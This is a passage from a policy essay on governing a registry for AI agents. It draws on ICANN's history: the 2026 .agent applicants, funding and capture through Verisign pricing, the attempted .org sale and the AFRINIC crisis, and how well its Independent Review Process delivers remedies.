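Even the figure for Africa overstates how widely the continent took part. Those seven applicants submitted 16 applications, and ten came from one company in the Seychelles. CircleID's *ICANN’s New gTLD Round Draws 16 African Applications* reports that the businessman Lu Heng controls the company. In the previous round, in 2012, Africa supplied 17 of 1,930 applications, so its share was about 1% in both rounds. The 2026 round also drew only 21 applications for endings in non-Latin scripts, and CircleID's *Low IDN Applications Raise Concerns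 for ICANN’s 2026 New gTLD Round* reports that this worries governments.

These figures don't measure who takes part in making ICANN's policies. Running a domain ending is a business, and the standard application fee alone was $227,000. But successful applicants will also make rules for name holders. CircleID's *From Apps to Agents* counts 13 applications for .agent, including one from Google, while Coleman reported 10 companies. People in Africa may one day have to decide whether to trust a .agent name under rules that nobody in Africa helped to write.

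### A registry with nothing to inherit

ICANN could survive these arguments because it started with the root, which people already used and still needed even if they disliked ICANN's board. It also had a steward, the US government, that could refuse to give up oversight until ICANN accepted safeguards. The board probably would not have given others the power to dismiss it if the Commerce Department had not been waiting for a credible plan.

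No list of agents exists that everyone already relies on, so nobody holds one that they could release on conditions. The founders of an agent registry could copy ICANN's bylaws word for word, and banks might still ignore it. The engineers' committee of 1996 failed even though it had a detailed constitution with seats for different interests.

But the authority ICANN inherited was less secure than it looks. In January 1998 Postel asked eight of the organisations that ran root servers to copy the root from his computer instead of the official one. They did, until the US government made him stop. Froomkin pointed out that control of the root consists largely of publishing data that other people choose to rely on. Many of those people never worked for the government. ICANN had inherited their habit of relying on that data, and people can come to rely on a new list in the same way.

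The Legal Entity Identifier, the optional company code in ANS, is a good example. It had no predecessor that everyone used. After the financial crisis of 2008, regulators wanted to know which companies were party to which trades, and the G20 governments backed a common code. A Swiss foundation has managed the system since 2014, supervised by a committee of public authorities. Many companies got a code because they needed one to trade. Since 2018, European rules have in effect barred investment firms from making many kinds of trade for a corporate client that lacks one.

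So a registry doesn't need to inherit its authority if another institution can make people use it. For agents, that institution could be a group of banks, a payment network or a financial regulator. It could also act as the steward that agent registries lack, by refusing to rely on a registry until agents' owners can appeal against delisting and people outside the industry have seats on the registry's board.

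Timing would matter a great deal. The US government had leverage over ICANN because it still held the contract. A bank has leverage over a registry before it builds the registry's credentials into its payment systems, and much less once thousands of its customers depend on them. Banks may also use their leverage poorly, because a bank cares about fraud losses and has little reason to insist on fair treatment for a student whose experimental agent the registry refuses.

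ICANN could act as a steward for .agent by holding the winning applicant to the promises in its bid, but it would have no such leverage over registries outside the DNS.

### Attendance and acceptance

Many of ICANN's defenders say that its authority now comes from its openness. Anyone can attend its meetings, join a working group and comment on a draft. A CircleID essay (2023) praises ICANN for being open, inclusive, transparent and accountable, and for making policy from the bottom up. If openness does confer authority, the founders of an agent registry should begin by inviting everyone to help write the rules.

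Lu Heng, the businessman behind the ten applications from the Seychelles, thinks it is badly wrong. In CircleID's *The Multi-Stakeholder Mirage*, he distinguishes stakeholders, who are affected by a decision, from principals, who can authorise it. ICANN's meeting in early 2026 had 2,195 attendees, but an average of only 47 people were in the room at each session. The users' advisory committee has fifteen members to represent about six billion internet users. He argues that taking part in a meeting does not give people a mandate. He would let open meetings give advice, and he would limit registries to narrow technical tasks, such as keeping records unique and accurate.

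Lu has a direct interest in weaker registries. Another of his companies holds about 6.2 million internet addresses from Africa's regional address registry and has called for that registry to be wound up. His figures are still relevant, and 47 people can't consent on behalf of six billion. But his answer is to give more weight to the operators who run networks, because a registry's mistakes hurt them. That would work badly for agents, because the people hurt may not operate anything, like the family that lost €2,000 when the travel agency's agent vanished with it.

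Pari Esfandiari, replying in the comments, agreed that participation alone does not confer legitimacy. She said legitimacy also requires representation, accountability, transparency and fair procedure, and argued that a body with no sovereign above it has to keep earning acceptance. Others care more about results. On an ICANN mailing list in December 2024, Evan Leibovitch proposed copying aviation, where a UN agency and an airline association have separate roles and check each other. He pointed out that this arrangement has worked since the 1940s, even between countries at war. In reply, Nat Cohen complained that ICANN makes public policy without representing the public or being accountable to it.

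The survey evidence partly supports each side. In a later article on the same 467 insiders, *Institutional sources of legitimacy in multistakeholder global governance at ICANN*, Jongen and Scholte found that many, but not all, features of ICANN's purpose, procedures and performance went along with greater belief in its legitimacy. People's personal circumstances and the societies they came from also mattered. Because the study surveyed insiders, it can't show what would persuade a bank or a shopkeeper who has never been to an ICANN meeting.

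ICANN's record is hard to interpret too. The root has worked reliably for decades, and nearly everyone follows ICANN's rules. But registrars must follow them to sell .com names, so their compliance is weak evidence that they accept ICANN's right to rule. The rival roots of the 1990s are slightly better evidence. They also worked, but hardly anyone used them, so technical success is not enough without wide acceptance.

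On balance the case for acceptance is stronger, at least at the start. An agent registry needs banks, shops and platforms to rely on it, and they won't if its entries are unreliable, however many open meetings it holds. Participation probably matters more later, when the registry makes a decision that many of them dislike. They may put up with the decision if they had a fair chance to object, but otherwise they have a good reason to leave.

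Competition between agent registries could test this, because relying parties could leave. Suppose two registries checked owners equally well, but one made its rules in open meetings and the other made them in private. Researchers could wait until each delisted a popular agent, then count how many banks and shops still refused that agent a month later. If noticeably more of them still followed the open registry's decision, participation would have given it some authority that good results alone did not. If the numbers were the same, the result would support Lu's argument.

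Surveys before and after the delisting would help to separate genuine acceptance from convenience. They should concentrate on people who had never attended a meeting, including customers who had lost money to an agent. The gap between ICANN's participants and its informed outsiders was 0.27 points on the five-point scale. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large, researchers would need about 175 people in each group, whereas Jongen and Scholte had 62 informed outsiders.

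## Whether a registry can be kept from capture

Banks and shops can leave a registry whose decisions they dislike, but only if they notice the problem and have somewhere else to go. A rule-making body is captured when a party it is supposed to govern steers it against the interests of everyone else. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule. A company may supply most of the body's income, hold a contract that nobody can take away, buy the registry outright, or tie up its board in court. The internet's registries have faced all of these.

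### Who pays ICANN

In the year to June 2026, ICANN took in $174.4 million. Domain Brief's *ICANN nimmt mehr ein* gives the main figures from the audited accounts:

| Source of income | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Registry operators | 97.8 | 56.1% |
| Registrars | 67.3 | 38.6% |
| Country-code endings (voluntary) | 2.3 | 1.3% |
| Everything else | 7.0 | 4.0% |

About 95% of the money therefore comes from registries and registrars under contract to ICANN. One registry and one registrar together supply 38%. The accounts don't name them, but they are almost certainly Verisign, which runs .com, and GoDaddy, the largest registrar. The share was 44% in 2023, or about $66 million, according to ICANN's *Report of Independent Auditors and Consolidated Financial Statements*. Since 38% of the 2026 total is also about $66 million, the two largest payers' contribution has hardly changed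 while other income has grown.

Many financial regulators are funded by fees from the firms they supervise, so fees alone don't prove capture. The type of fee matters more. Transaction fees, which rise with the number of names registered and renewed, provided 69% of ICANN's operating funding in the nine months to March (ICANN, 2026). ICANN would therefore lose money if it made names harder to get. A registry that charged for each agent would have the same reason to be lenient with an owner who enrolled ten thousand of them.

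Registrars also vote each year on part of what they pay. In July 2026, registrars with 73.10% of the voting weight approved the fee, those with 0.68% opposed it and those with 26.22% did not vote, according to Votenet Solutions' *Certification of Results and Audit Report on Activity and Integrity* (2026). Approval takes two-thirds, so a few more large abstentions would have blocked it. If that happened, ICANN could collect the money from registry operators under its standard registry contract, which reduces the threat.

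ICANN's savings protect it better. Its reserve fund held $212 million in March 2026, and its operations cost about $12 million a month, so it could run for well over a year with no income. The rule on directors' conflicts of interest is weaker. In 2023, four of the voting directors ran or helped govern domain registries that paid ICANN. They abstained on matters where they saw a conflict, but each decided what counted as one.

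A new agent registry would have no reserve and perhaps only a handful of large payers. Senator Warner's draft bill would stop a certification body from earning most of its revenue from one provider or platform, and ICANN would easily pass that test. Founders could set a stricter limit, such as 10% from any one company. But a company that ran half the world's agents would then pay no more than 10% of the registry's costs, and smaller owners would have to make up the difference.

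Voluntary payments are unlikely to fill the gap. The operators of country-code endings decide how much to give ICANN. DENIC, which runs .de, gave $130,000, less than a cent per name.

### The price of a .com name

On 1 November 2026, Verisign raised the yearly price it charges registrars for a .com name from $10.26 to $10.97. With roughly 160 million .com names, the extra 71 cents is worth more than $100 million a year. Verisign's operating margin was already 68% in 2025 (Domain Name Wire, 2026), among the highest of any large American company.

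A registrant who dislikes the price can change registrars, but every registrar buys .com names from Verisign. Changing to another ending means giving up an address that customers already know.

Two contracts limit the price. Verisign's agreement with NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that planned ICANN, allows increases of up to 7% in each of the last four years of a six-year term. Verisign's registry agreement with ICANN must also permit any increase.

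The Obama administration froze Verisign's wholesale price for a .com domain at $7.85. CircleID's *U.S. Government Extends Its Cooperative Agreement With Verisign* (2018) reported that the Trump administration had agreed to end the freeze. Verisign still needed ICANN's approval, which it got in 2020. Alongside the contract change, Verisign promised ICANN $20 million over five years for DNS security work. The price has since risen by about 40%.

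A 2024 letter published by Senator Warren's office suggested that ICANN and Verisign "may have a collusive relationship". The timing of the payment looks bad. But $4 million a year was less than 3% of ICANN's income, and ICANN has long maintained that it is not a price regulator and that competition questions belong to the US government. That position benefits Verisign, its biggest payer, whether or not the payment influenced it.

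It is easier to show that competition would lower the price of .com names. In the early 2000s, ICANN invited bids to run .net, and Verisign cut its fee from $6.00 to $3.50 to keep the contract, according to TurnCommerce's *Public Comment on the Proposed Renewal of the Registry Agreement for .Com* (2024). TurnCommerce invests in domain names and would benefit from cheaper ones, but its example is good because the same company did the same work for less. The American Economic Liberties Project, a campaign group, estimates a fair wholesale price for .com at between $0.87 and $4.37.

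ICANN has never put .com out to bid. Its contract with Verisign entitles the company to renewal if it meets certain conditions, and ICANN said in 2011 that deliberately breaching that clause would expose ICANN to liability. When the contract came up for renewal in November 2024, board papers from ICANN (2024) recorded that Verisign had met the conditions, and ICANN renewed the contract until 2030.

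The US government did no better that month. NTIA wrote in *The .com Cooperative Agreement* (2024) that a lower price would be in the public's interest but that months of talks had failed to produce one. Any change needed Verisign's consent, so the old terms renewed automatically. Verisign has pointed out, according to Domain Incite, that its contract with ICANN would survive if the agreement ended. NTIA warned that prices could then go higher.

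The government's cap has slowed the increases but can't reverse them. If Verisign takes every increase it is allowed, a .com name will cost registrars $13.42 by the end of the term. Its chief executive, Jim Bidzos, still complains that registrars may charge what they like while Verisign may not (Murphy, 2026, *More Verisign bitchiness as .com price rise revealed*).

The operator of .agent would have more freedom than Verisign. ICANN's standard contract for new domain endings has no price cap. The consultant Michael Palage asked ICANN to move .net onto that contract, and Domain Incite's *com is shrinking but Verisign raises prices again anyway* observes that the move would let Verisign raise .net prices at will. The standard contract also has a strong right of renewal. Verisign's agreement with the US government bars it from selling .com names directly to the public, a restriction that NTIA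 says is not standard for other registries.

Anyone who wants a price limit or regular bidding for an agent registry should therefore put it in the first contract, while the operator is still competing for the job.

### The attempt to buy .org

The Internet Society owns Public Interest Registry, which runs .org and provides most of the society's income. In November 2019 the society agreed to sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. ICANN, which some accounts wrongly describe as the seller, prevented the sale by refusing its consent.

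The society had a respectable reason to sell, since an endowment would free it from depending on one product. But .org had more than 10 million names at about $10 a year, so Ethos was offering about eleven years' revenue, which raised the question of how it planned to earn the money back. Less than five months earlier, ICANN had removed the limit on .org prices, although almost all of the more than 3,000 public comments opposed the idea. The registrar Namecheap took ICANN to an Independent Review over that decision. A former ICANN chief executive was also advising Ethos.

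Ethos offered to limit price increases to an average of 10% a year for eight years. Compounded, this would have let the price rise from $9.93 to about $21. Ethos also proposed a council with a veto over some policies on free expression and users' data.

Under Public Interest Registry's contract with ICANN, a change of control required ICANN's consent. Charities campaigned against the deal, members of Congress wrote letters, and Esther Dyson and other internet veterans offered to run .org through a non-profit cooperative. On 15 April 2020, California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, urged ICANN to refuse. His office supervises charitable corporations in the state, including ICANN. The board refused consent on 30 April. It objected to replacing a non-profit with a company that answered to investors, and to the deal's $360 million of debt.

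It's hard to say which of these pressures was decisive. Only ICANN had a contractual right to block the sale, but it had spent months considering whether to do so, and had recently lifted the price cap despite overwhelming opposition. Becerra's letter probably mattered a lot because he had legal power over ICANN, but he might never have written it if the charities had not made the sale a public issue.

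The winner of .agent will also need ICANN's consent to transfer it. ANS has no equivalent safeguard yet, so the owner of a registration authority could sell it, and outsiders would have no established right to object. Founders could create that right by contract. They could also set up the registry as a charity in a place where an active official supervises charities. A registry based elsewhere might have no official like Becerra to challenge a sale.

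After losing .org, Ethos bought control of Donuts, a large registry operator now called Identity Digital, in 2021. DNSid began at Identity Digital, and one of the company's subsidiaries has applied for .agent.

### Africa's address registry

AFRINIC, a non-profit in Mauritius, allocates internet addresses to networks across Africa. The addresses are numbers that identify machines, and they have become valuable because the older kind has run out. AFRINIC's members, mostly network operators, elect its board.

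Between 2013 and 2016, AFRINIC allocated 6.2 million addresses to Lu Heng's company, Cloud Innovation. It later accused the company of using addresses outside Africa and for purposes other than those stated in its application. In 2021 AFRINIC moved to end Cloud Innovation's membership and take the addresses back. The company denied breaking the rules and sued.

The two sides were badly matched, since the addresses were worth well over $150 million at 2021 prices, while AFRINIC's yearly budget was a few million. In July 2021, at Cloud Innovation's request, a court in Mauritius froze AFRINIC's bank accounts, and the registry struggled to pay its staff until it regained access to them. Further lawsuits delayed board elections. By 2022 AFRINIC had too few directors to make valid decisions, and it soon also lost its chief executive. In September 2023 the court appointed a receiver to keep the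 registry running and organise an election.

The election took two more years. The receiver annulled a vote in June 2025 after a dispute over a power of attorney, and in July Cloud Innovation called for AFRINIC to be wound up. Members elected eight directors in September 2025. Even then, some people feared capture by African governments, because their alliance, Smart Africa, had endorsed candidates.

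Whether Cloud Innovation captured AFRINIC depends on who was right about the addresses. If AFRINIC was applying its rules fairly, a rich member used the courts to disable the body that was supposed to govern it. If AFRINIC was wrong, the courts protected a business from losing its main asset. AFRINIC's record makes it hard to give it the benefit of the doubt, because its 2021 audit found that more than 4 million other addresses had been misappropriated in a scandal involving one of its own staff. Either way, one dispute should not have left a continent's registry without a working board for three years.

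The courts slowly rescued AFRINIC after their own orders had helped to cripple it. ICANN could do little more than write stern letters. Its policy on regional address registries covered recognising new ones but had no procedure for withdrawing recognition from a failed one. The registries began drafting a replacement policy only after the crisis was well under way.

An agent registry could easily end up in the same position. If it delisted an agent that earned its owner a million dollars a day, the owner could afford to contest the decision for years. A court could appoint a receiver for this registry too, since it would have to be incorporated somewhere, but its founders should assume that help will come late. They could keep money for legal costs in a separate fund, let directors stay in office until members elect successors, and have a second operator ready to take over the database. Christopher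 Drake's plan already provides for a copy of the database in escrow. These measures would keep the registry working while a tribunal decided the dispute.

### Thirteen applicants for .agent

ICANN's handling of the competition for .agent could show whether money decides who runs a registry for agents. CircleID's *OpenAI, Meta and Registry Operators Seek New gTLDs* counts 13 applicants, based on ICANN's own list of contested endings, which is better evidence than the count of ten in some press reports. The applicants include OpenAI, Meta and Charleston Road Registry, a Google company. According to CircleID, they also include an entity that gives Alibaba Cloud's website as its own, and Radix, XYZ and Intercap, which run many endings as a business.

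At the standard fee of $227,000, Charleston Road's 39 applications for domain endings would cost $8.9 million and OpenAI's 15 would cost $3.4 million. Both companies also want .mcp, the name of a widely used protocol that connects AI models to other software.

ICANN's rules for this round prevent the winner from keeping a generic ending entirely for itself, so OpenAI couldn't run .agent and admit only its own agents. It could still set the price and many of the conditions for its competitors. It would also see new names as people registered them, which might reveal a rival's product before its launch.

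Balázs Nemethi's Open Agent Registry is the community applicant for .agent and wants an identifiable person behind every name. It may ask for a Community Priority Evaluation, in which an outside firm hired by ICANN judges whether the applicant represents a community, according to ICANN's June guide (2026). An applicant that passes takes priority over higher bidders.

In the 2012 round, the evaluators gave up to four points on each of four criteria:

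- whether the community was clearly defined, organised and large enough
- how closely the proposed ending matched the community's name
- whether the rules for registering and using names suited the community
- how much support and opposition the application had

*12 out of 16* (Nemethi, 2025) reports that only five community applications reached the pass mark of 14 out of 16. The applicants for .gay and .music each scored 10. The .gay applicant lost all four points for the match between name and community, because the evaluators thought that "gay" did not cover everyone it claimed to represent. The .music applicant lost all four points for how it defined its community.

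Nemethi reported that working drafts for the 2026 round lowered the pass mark to 12. That would not have saved .gay or .music, but it could matter for .agent. The word "agent" also describes people who sell houses, insurance and holidays, so Open Agent Registry could score badly on the match between name and community, which was worth four points under the old scoring. If it lost all four and no others, it would finish with exactly 12. Any doubt about whether the builders and users of AI agents are a community, or opposition from anybody important, would then make the application fail, which may well happen.

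If no community applicant passes, the remaining applicants go to an auction run for ICANN, and the highest bidder wins. Nobody knows how much .agent would sell for, but the record from the last round is $135 million, for .web. Verisign announced only after that auction that it had financed the winning bidder. Rivals in that round could also settle privately, with the winner paying the losers to withdraw. New rules ban such settlements, and CircleID's *After the Close* says this could make contests more expensive. A small community applicant would have almost no chance of outbidding Google or OpenAI, which is why Dyson, in an essay for the Agent Community, argued that ICANN should not auction .agent.

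ICANN has an awkward financial interest in the result, because it may receive a very large sum from an auction if a community applicant fails and nothing extra if the applicant passes. This conflict should not be overstated, since an outside firm does the scoring and ICANN keeps auction proceeds apart from its operating budget and spends them on grants. In June 2026, it still held $238.5 million from the last round's auctions.

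ICANN published the applications on 7 October but has not yet approved any of the 13, and neither the community evaluation nor an auction has taken place. The Agent Community's *CPE, auctions, and the 2026 gTLD round* estimates that evaluations will take 14 to 20 months, and longer for contested endings, so nobody is likely to run .agent before late 2027.

Even if a community applicant wins .agent, a commercial operator could later buy the company. The company that won priority for .hotel as a community applicant later passed to Afilias, a commercial registry operator that is now part of Identity Digital. A buyer would inherit the promises in the community application, because they become part of the contract. But a buyer with little interest in the community might enforce them half-heartedly, and ICANN would have to notice and insist on proper enforcement. People who rely on .agent names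 should want the contract to let them, as well as ICANN, complain about weak enforcement.

### What the backers of agent identity sell

A company can also influence a registry by helping to write the standard it uses. Many of the companies behind ANS sell something that it requires:

| Company | Role in agent naming | What it sells |
|---|---|---|
| GoDaddy | Began ANS | Domain names |
| DigiCert | Backs ANS | Certificates |
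| Infoblox | Backs ANS | Software for managing and protecting the DNS |
| Cloudflare | Backs ANS | DNS services, network security and domain names |
| Cisco | Backs ANS | Network equipment and security |
| Salesforce | Backs ANS | Business software, including AI agents |
| Identity Digital | Began DNSid | Domain names, as a registry operator |

An agent in ANS needs a domain name, two certificates and several DNS records, so most of these companies would gain customers if banks began to require ANS. The title of Alan Wallace's CircleID article says that every agent needs a name and "the Domain Industry Would Like to Sell It".

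This doesn't make ANS a bad design, since people who sell certificates know a lot about how certificates fail. But it affects which designs get built. An identifier like Drake's, which costs almost nothing to create and needs no renewal, has no obvious backer among companies that depend on renewal fees. The industry could settle on a system with more yearly fees than agents need without any of these companies acting in bad faith.

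Palage has complained that Verisign, Public Interest Registry, GoDaddy and Identity Digital control almost the whole market for running generic domain endings. A bank choosing between ANS and DNSid would be choosing between standards that began at two of these four companies.

In CircleID's *Why We Changed Our Minds About New TLDs*, Mark Jeftovic, co-founder of the registrar easyDNS, recalls that his company called the last expansion of domain endings largely a cash grab. It has now decided to take part in the next one because he expects that more of its customers may one day be software agents than people. He may be right about the technology, but registrars also have much to gain from having agents as customers.

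The main protection against capture is openness. Anyone can read the ANS and DNSid drafts and write competing software, and the Linux Foundation's steering committee makes it harder for GoDaddy to change ANS alone. But eleven backers with similar businesses could still agree with one another. The committee would be a more convincing safeguard if it included a few organisations that would have to pay for ANS and gain nothing from selling it, such as a bank, a consumer group or a trade association for small shops.

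### What the industry contributes

People in the domain business reasonably answer much of this criticism by saying that their money and skill make the system work. The .com registry handles an average of more than 300 billion queries a day while under constant attack. NTIA called Verisign a "responsible steward" in the same statement in which it regretted the company's prices. Overpaying for a name by a few dollars harms a customer far less than losing a website for a week.

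Industry fees also pay for the openness that ICANN's defenders admire. ICANN reports spending $108 million on operations in the nine months to March 2026, including $44 million on meetings and other support for participants. Ordinary users have never offered to pay for this. When agents began to cause trouble, domain companies paid engineers to work on identity while most governments were still discussing definitions.

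A registry can, however, hire a skilled company without giving it control of the rules. In the current round, every applicant must use a technical operator that ICANN has approved (ICANN, 2026). Public Interest Registry already sets policy for .org and pays Identity Digital to run the machines. The bidding for .net is even better evidence, because Verisign went on running that ending well for $2.50 less per name.

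An agent registry will probably depend on money from companies that own agents or sell names to them, because nobody else has a strong enough reason to pay. Its best protection against capture is to make each payer and operator replaceable. In 2003, after ICANN had invited bids, .org moved from Verisign to Public Interest Registry with more than two million names, and websites and email kept working. An agent registry's contract with its operator could schedule a similar move about every six years, and the registry could rehearse it beforehand.

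## Whether people can challenge the registry's own decisions

If an agent registry removes a firm's agent by mistake, the firm needs somebody outside the registry who can quickly examine the decision and undo it. A contract that lets the registry replace its operator every six years does not meet that need. ICANN sends complaints against itself to arbitration through the Independent Review Process (IRP). Claimants have won most of the cases that reached a ruling, but Sophia Bekele, who won one of them, argues that winning brought no useful remedy.

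### How the Independent Review Process works

ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* lets any person, company or group file a claim if they were directly harmed by a decision or failure to act, whether by the board or an ordinary employee. The claimant has to show that the decision or failure broke ICANN's articles of incorporation or bylaws, so a claim can't succeed just because a decision was foolish.

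The International Centre for Dispute Resolution (ICDR) administers the cases, and three arbitrators hear each one. ICANN and the claimant each choose one arbitrator from a Standing Panel of experts, and those two choose the third. ICANN did not name the panel's first twelve members until September 2024, more than a decade after promising to create it.

The arbitrators examine the facts afresh, without presuming that ICANN was right. But when a claim concerns the board's duty to act in ICANN's interests, they must accept any reasonable business judgment by the board. They can declare that ICANN broke its rules and recommend that it suspend a decision. The bylaws do not list awarding damages or making the decision in the board's place among the arbitrators' powers. Either side can appeal to the full Standing Panel within 60 days.

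Much of this dates from 2016. Before then, cases covered only the board's actions, and ICANN argued that the rulings were only advice. Commenters on the reforms wanted a binding and affordable process, according to an ICANN summary. The new bylaws extended cases to staff conduct, made rulings binding and created the appeal. They also made ICANN pay for the arbitrators, whereas under the old rules a losing claimant could have to pay everything. Each side still pays its own lawyers unless the arbitrators find the loser's case frivolous or abusive.

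The bylaws set a six-month target for rulings, but a late ruling gives nobody grounds for a claim. In the cases up to 2022 listed by ICANNWiki, a reference site on internet governance, the typical wait for a ruling was about 20 months and the shortest was about 11. The two claimants who filed after the 2016 reforms and had won by 2022 waited 30 and 34 months.

The arbitrators and administration cost about $125,000 in a joint case over .hotel and .eco, $408,000 in the .africa case and $856,000 in Namecheap's case over price limits. Lawyers' fees are extra, and Bekele puts them in the millions. One applicant for .shop lost its case in 2017 because it had not paid its share of the costs.

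### What DotConnectAfrica won

Bekele's company, DotConnectAfrica, applied for .africa in March 2012. Its rival was ZA Central Registry, a South African company with the African Union's support. In 2013 the Governmental Advisory Committee advised ICANN to reject DotConnectAfrica's application, and a committee of ICANN's board rejected it.

The arbitrators' ruling, ICDR's *Final Declaration* (2015), shows that little reasoning or inquiry supported that decision. Heather Dryden, who chaired the governments' committee, testified that the committee had given no reasons for its objection. Asked about the African Union's standing in the committee, she said, "We leave things unclear so we don't have conflict." Nobody had given DotConnectAfrica notice or a chance to reply, and the board had not looked into the matter before accepting the committee's advice. The arbitrators ruled unanimously that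 ICANN had broken its duty to act fairly.

DotConnectAfrica had asked the arbitrators to recommend that ICANN stop preparing to give .africa to a rival applicant and allow DotConnectAfrica at least 18 months to collect government endorsements. The arbitrators recommended only that ICANN hold .africa back and let DotConnectAfrica's application continue through the rest of the evaluation. ICANN paid for the arbitration, and DotConnectAfrica paid its own lawyers.

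The board ordered its staff to resume the evaluation a week later, according to Domain Mondo (2015). But applicants for .africa needed the support of at least 60% of the continent's governments, and Domain Incite's *New gTLD program thrown into chaos as ICANN loses .africa case* predicted that DotConnectAfrica would fail because it lacked that support. *ICANN obtains favorable judgment in lawsuit brought by DotConnectAfrica* (2021), from Jones Day, the law firm that defended ICANN, confirms that it did.

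DotConnectAfrica then sued in California. During the arbitration, it had argued that it needed stronger procedures because ICANN's terms barred applicants from going to court. The arbitrators gave it seven procedural advantages, including interim relief, according to Justia's *DotConnectAfrica Trust v. Internet Corporation for Assigned Names & Numbers*. In 2019 the trial court applied a doctrine called judicial estoppel and refused to let the company take the opposite position. The Court of Appeal agreed in September 2021. The company objected in CircleID (2021) that the doctrine applies only to a party that benefited from its earlier position. It had benefited, but only by winning an arbitration that didn't get it .africa, which ZA Central Registry has run since 2017.

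Bekele is right that no court ever ruled on her evidence of misconduct, but in her CircleID account she treats the misconduct as proved and doesn't mention the missing endorsements. Her complaint that ICANN rewrote endorsements appears to concern a letter that ICANN's staff drafted for the African Union in support of the rival. According to Domain Incite, the arbitrators declined to say whether drafting the letter was wrong. ICANN said it would have done the same for DotConnectAfrica if any government had supported it.

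### Ten winners and what they got

ICANNWiki lists 22 cases to 2022. Arbitrators ruled on 15 of them and found against ICANN in ten, although its victory over Afilias' demands for specific relief makes .web a partial win. Five other cases ended without a ruling, and two were still open. Comparing the ten wins with what happened later gives a rough test of Bekele's conclusion:

| Claimant and subject | Ruling | What happened later |
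|---|---|---|
| ICM Registry, .xxx | 2010 | ICM got .xxx |
| DotConnectAfrica, .africa | 2015 | A rival got .africa |
| Dot Registry, .inc, .llc and .llp | 2016 | Rivals got .inc and .llc |
| Corn Lake, .charity | 2016 | Corn Lake got .charity |
| Gulf Cooperation Council, .persiangulf | 2016 | The ending it opposed does not exist |
| dot Sport, .sport | 2017 | A rival got .sport |
| Amazon, .amazon | 2017 | Amazon got .amazon |
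| Asia Green, .islam and .halal | 2017 | Neither ending exists |
| Afilias, .web | 2021 | Verisign got .web after a confidential settlement |
| Namecheap, price limits | 2022 | ICANN did not restore them |

Four of the ten claimants got roughly what they wanted and five did not. The tenth dispute, over .web, was settled on secret terms. Bekele therefore overstates her case, but a claimant that spends two years and a great deal of money proving that ICANN broke its rules might reasonably expect better odds.

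Amazon's case is the clearest exception. Brazil and Peru objected to a company owning the name of a region they share, and ICANN's board rejected the company's applications on the advice of the governments' committee. The arbitrators found that the board had deferred to that advice when it should have used its own judgment, and that Amazon should have had a chance to answer the committee in writing. They rejected Amazon's claim of unequal treatment. Governments in the region negotiated with Amazon, but the talks failed, and in 2019 the board let the applications proceed anyway. Bekele writes that only "political intervention" resolved the matter, but without the ruling, the board's earlier rejection would probably have stood.

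Dot Registry's experience fits her argument much better. The company had sought priority as a community applicant, and the arbitrators found that ICANN's board had not applied the proper standards when it refused to reconsider the results. ICANN had to pay costs, which Bekele puts at $235,000, but she reports that the company's applications remained denied.

Namecheap also convinced arbitrators that ICANN had broken its bylaws and been too secretive when it removed the price limits on .org and .info, but the ruling changed little. The arbitrators recommended that ICANN hire an economist, decide whether the limits should return and, if so, approach the registries. ICANN commissioned an economic study, but its *Approved Resolutions* (2024) describe the recommendations as non-binding, and the board decided against new limits.

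Namecheap then went to a California court, which upheld the arbitrators' findings in February 2025 but refused in July to order ICANN to negotiate. The court said that because ICANN's board had considered the arbitrators' recommendations, there was "nothing for this Court to enforce". *Namecheap abandons fight for .org price caps* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Namecheap dropped a second arbitration that November. Public Interest Registry has not raised its .org price since the price cap ended, while the yearly price of a .info name has risen from $10.84 to $19. The effect of a binding ruling therefore depends on what it orders. If arbitrators order ICANN only to reconsider a decision, ICANN can comply and still reach the same result.

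The .web case suggests that a ruling may help a claimant negotiate a settlement. The arbitrators agreed with Afilias that ICANN had acted unfairly after Verisign secretly financed the winning bid, but refused to disqualify the bid. Afilias' successor, Altanovo, kept the dispute going until it settled. In *web could be a huge payday for Verisign*, Domain Incite suspects that Verisign paid Altanovo to stop. That would be a remedy of a sort, but it would come from a competitor, and only a claimant that could afford a decade of litigation would get it.

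Bekele's account of the .persiangulf case is wrong. She writes that the case ended in January 2026 because the claimant had been "legally dissolved" since 2018. The claimant was the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of Arab states that opposed the domain, and it won in 2016. The arbitrators called the decision-making of ICANN's board "virtually non-existent" and made ICANN pay the council's costs.

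The dissolved company was GCCIX, a Bahraini firm that wanted to run the .gcc domain ending. It filed its complaint in 2021, eight years after ICANN rejected its application. *ICANN wins IRP because complainant literally doesn’t exist* (Murphy, 2025) reports that the arbitrators dismissed the complaint in February 2025. They held that the firm could not legally run a domain ending because Bahrain had deleted its registration in 2018.

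GCCIX's *Claimant's Opposition to ICANN's Motion for Fees and Costs* (2025) acknowledges that the firm discussed its status with ICANN in January 2023, which also contradicts Bekele's claim that the problem went unnoticed for eight years. The firm got its registration back in April 2025, but two of the three arbitrators refused to reopen the case, and the firm appealed to the Standing Panel. If January 2026 is the date of a final dismissal, the dismissal must be of that appeal. The documents support a different criticism, that the parties spent more than three years and hundreds of thousands of dollars without a ruling on whether ICANN had treated the applicant fairly.

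### Why the arbitrators send decisions back

A reasonable reply to Bekele is that an independent review should check whether the board followed the rules and then return the decision to the board, because the board is responsible for the result. Courts often treat government agencies this way. BTW Media notes that the 2016 bylaws let arbitrators decide for themselves whether a breach occurred, but forbid them to replace a reasonable board judgment merely because they would have chosen differently.

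The .africa case shows why this makes sense. If the arbitrators had awarded the ending to DotConnectAfrica, three lawyers would have overridden the requirement that African governments support the applicant. The rival applicant, which had met that requirement, was not a party to the arbitration. DotConnectAfrica was entitled to a fair evaluation, which could still end in rejection.

But the argument depends on the board having a real choice to make when a decision is returned to it, so it is much weaker when the board has already made up its mind or the dispute has one right answer. In *The Public Interest and the Root*, published on CircleID, law professor Joanna Kulesza proposes a tribunal that could order binding remedies. John Curran replied that the Empowered Community already gives outsiders binding control over ICANN. But its five members are very unlikely to dismiss directors because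 one small company lost its listing.

### A firm delisted by mistake

A hypothetical translation company in Lima has five employees and an agent that quotes prices, accepts documents and collects payment. One morning the registry delists the agent because one of the registry's employees has confused the agent's identifier with a fraudster's, and by noon banks are refusing its payments. The company has €30,000 in the bank and spends €1,200 a day on wages and rent, so it can last 25 days without income.

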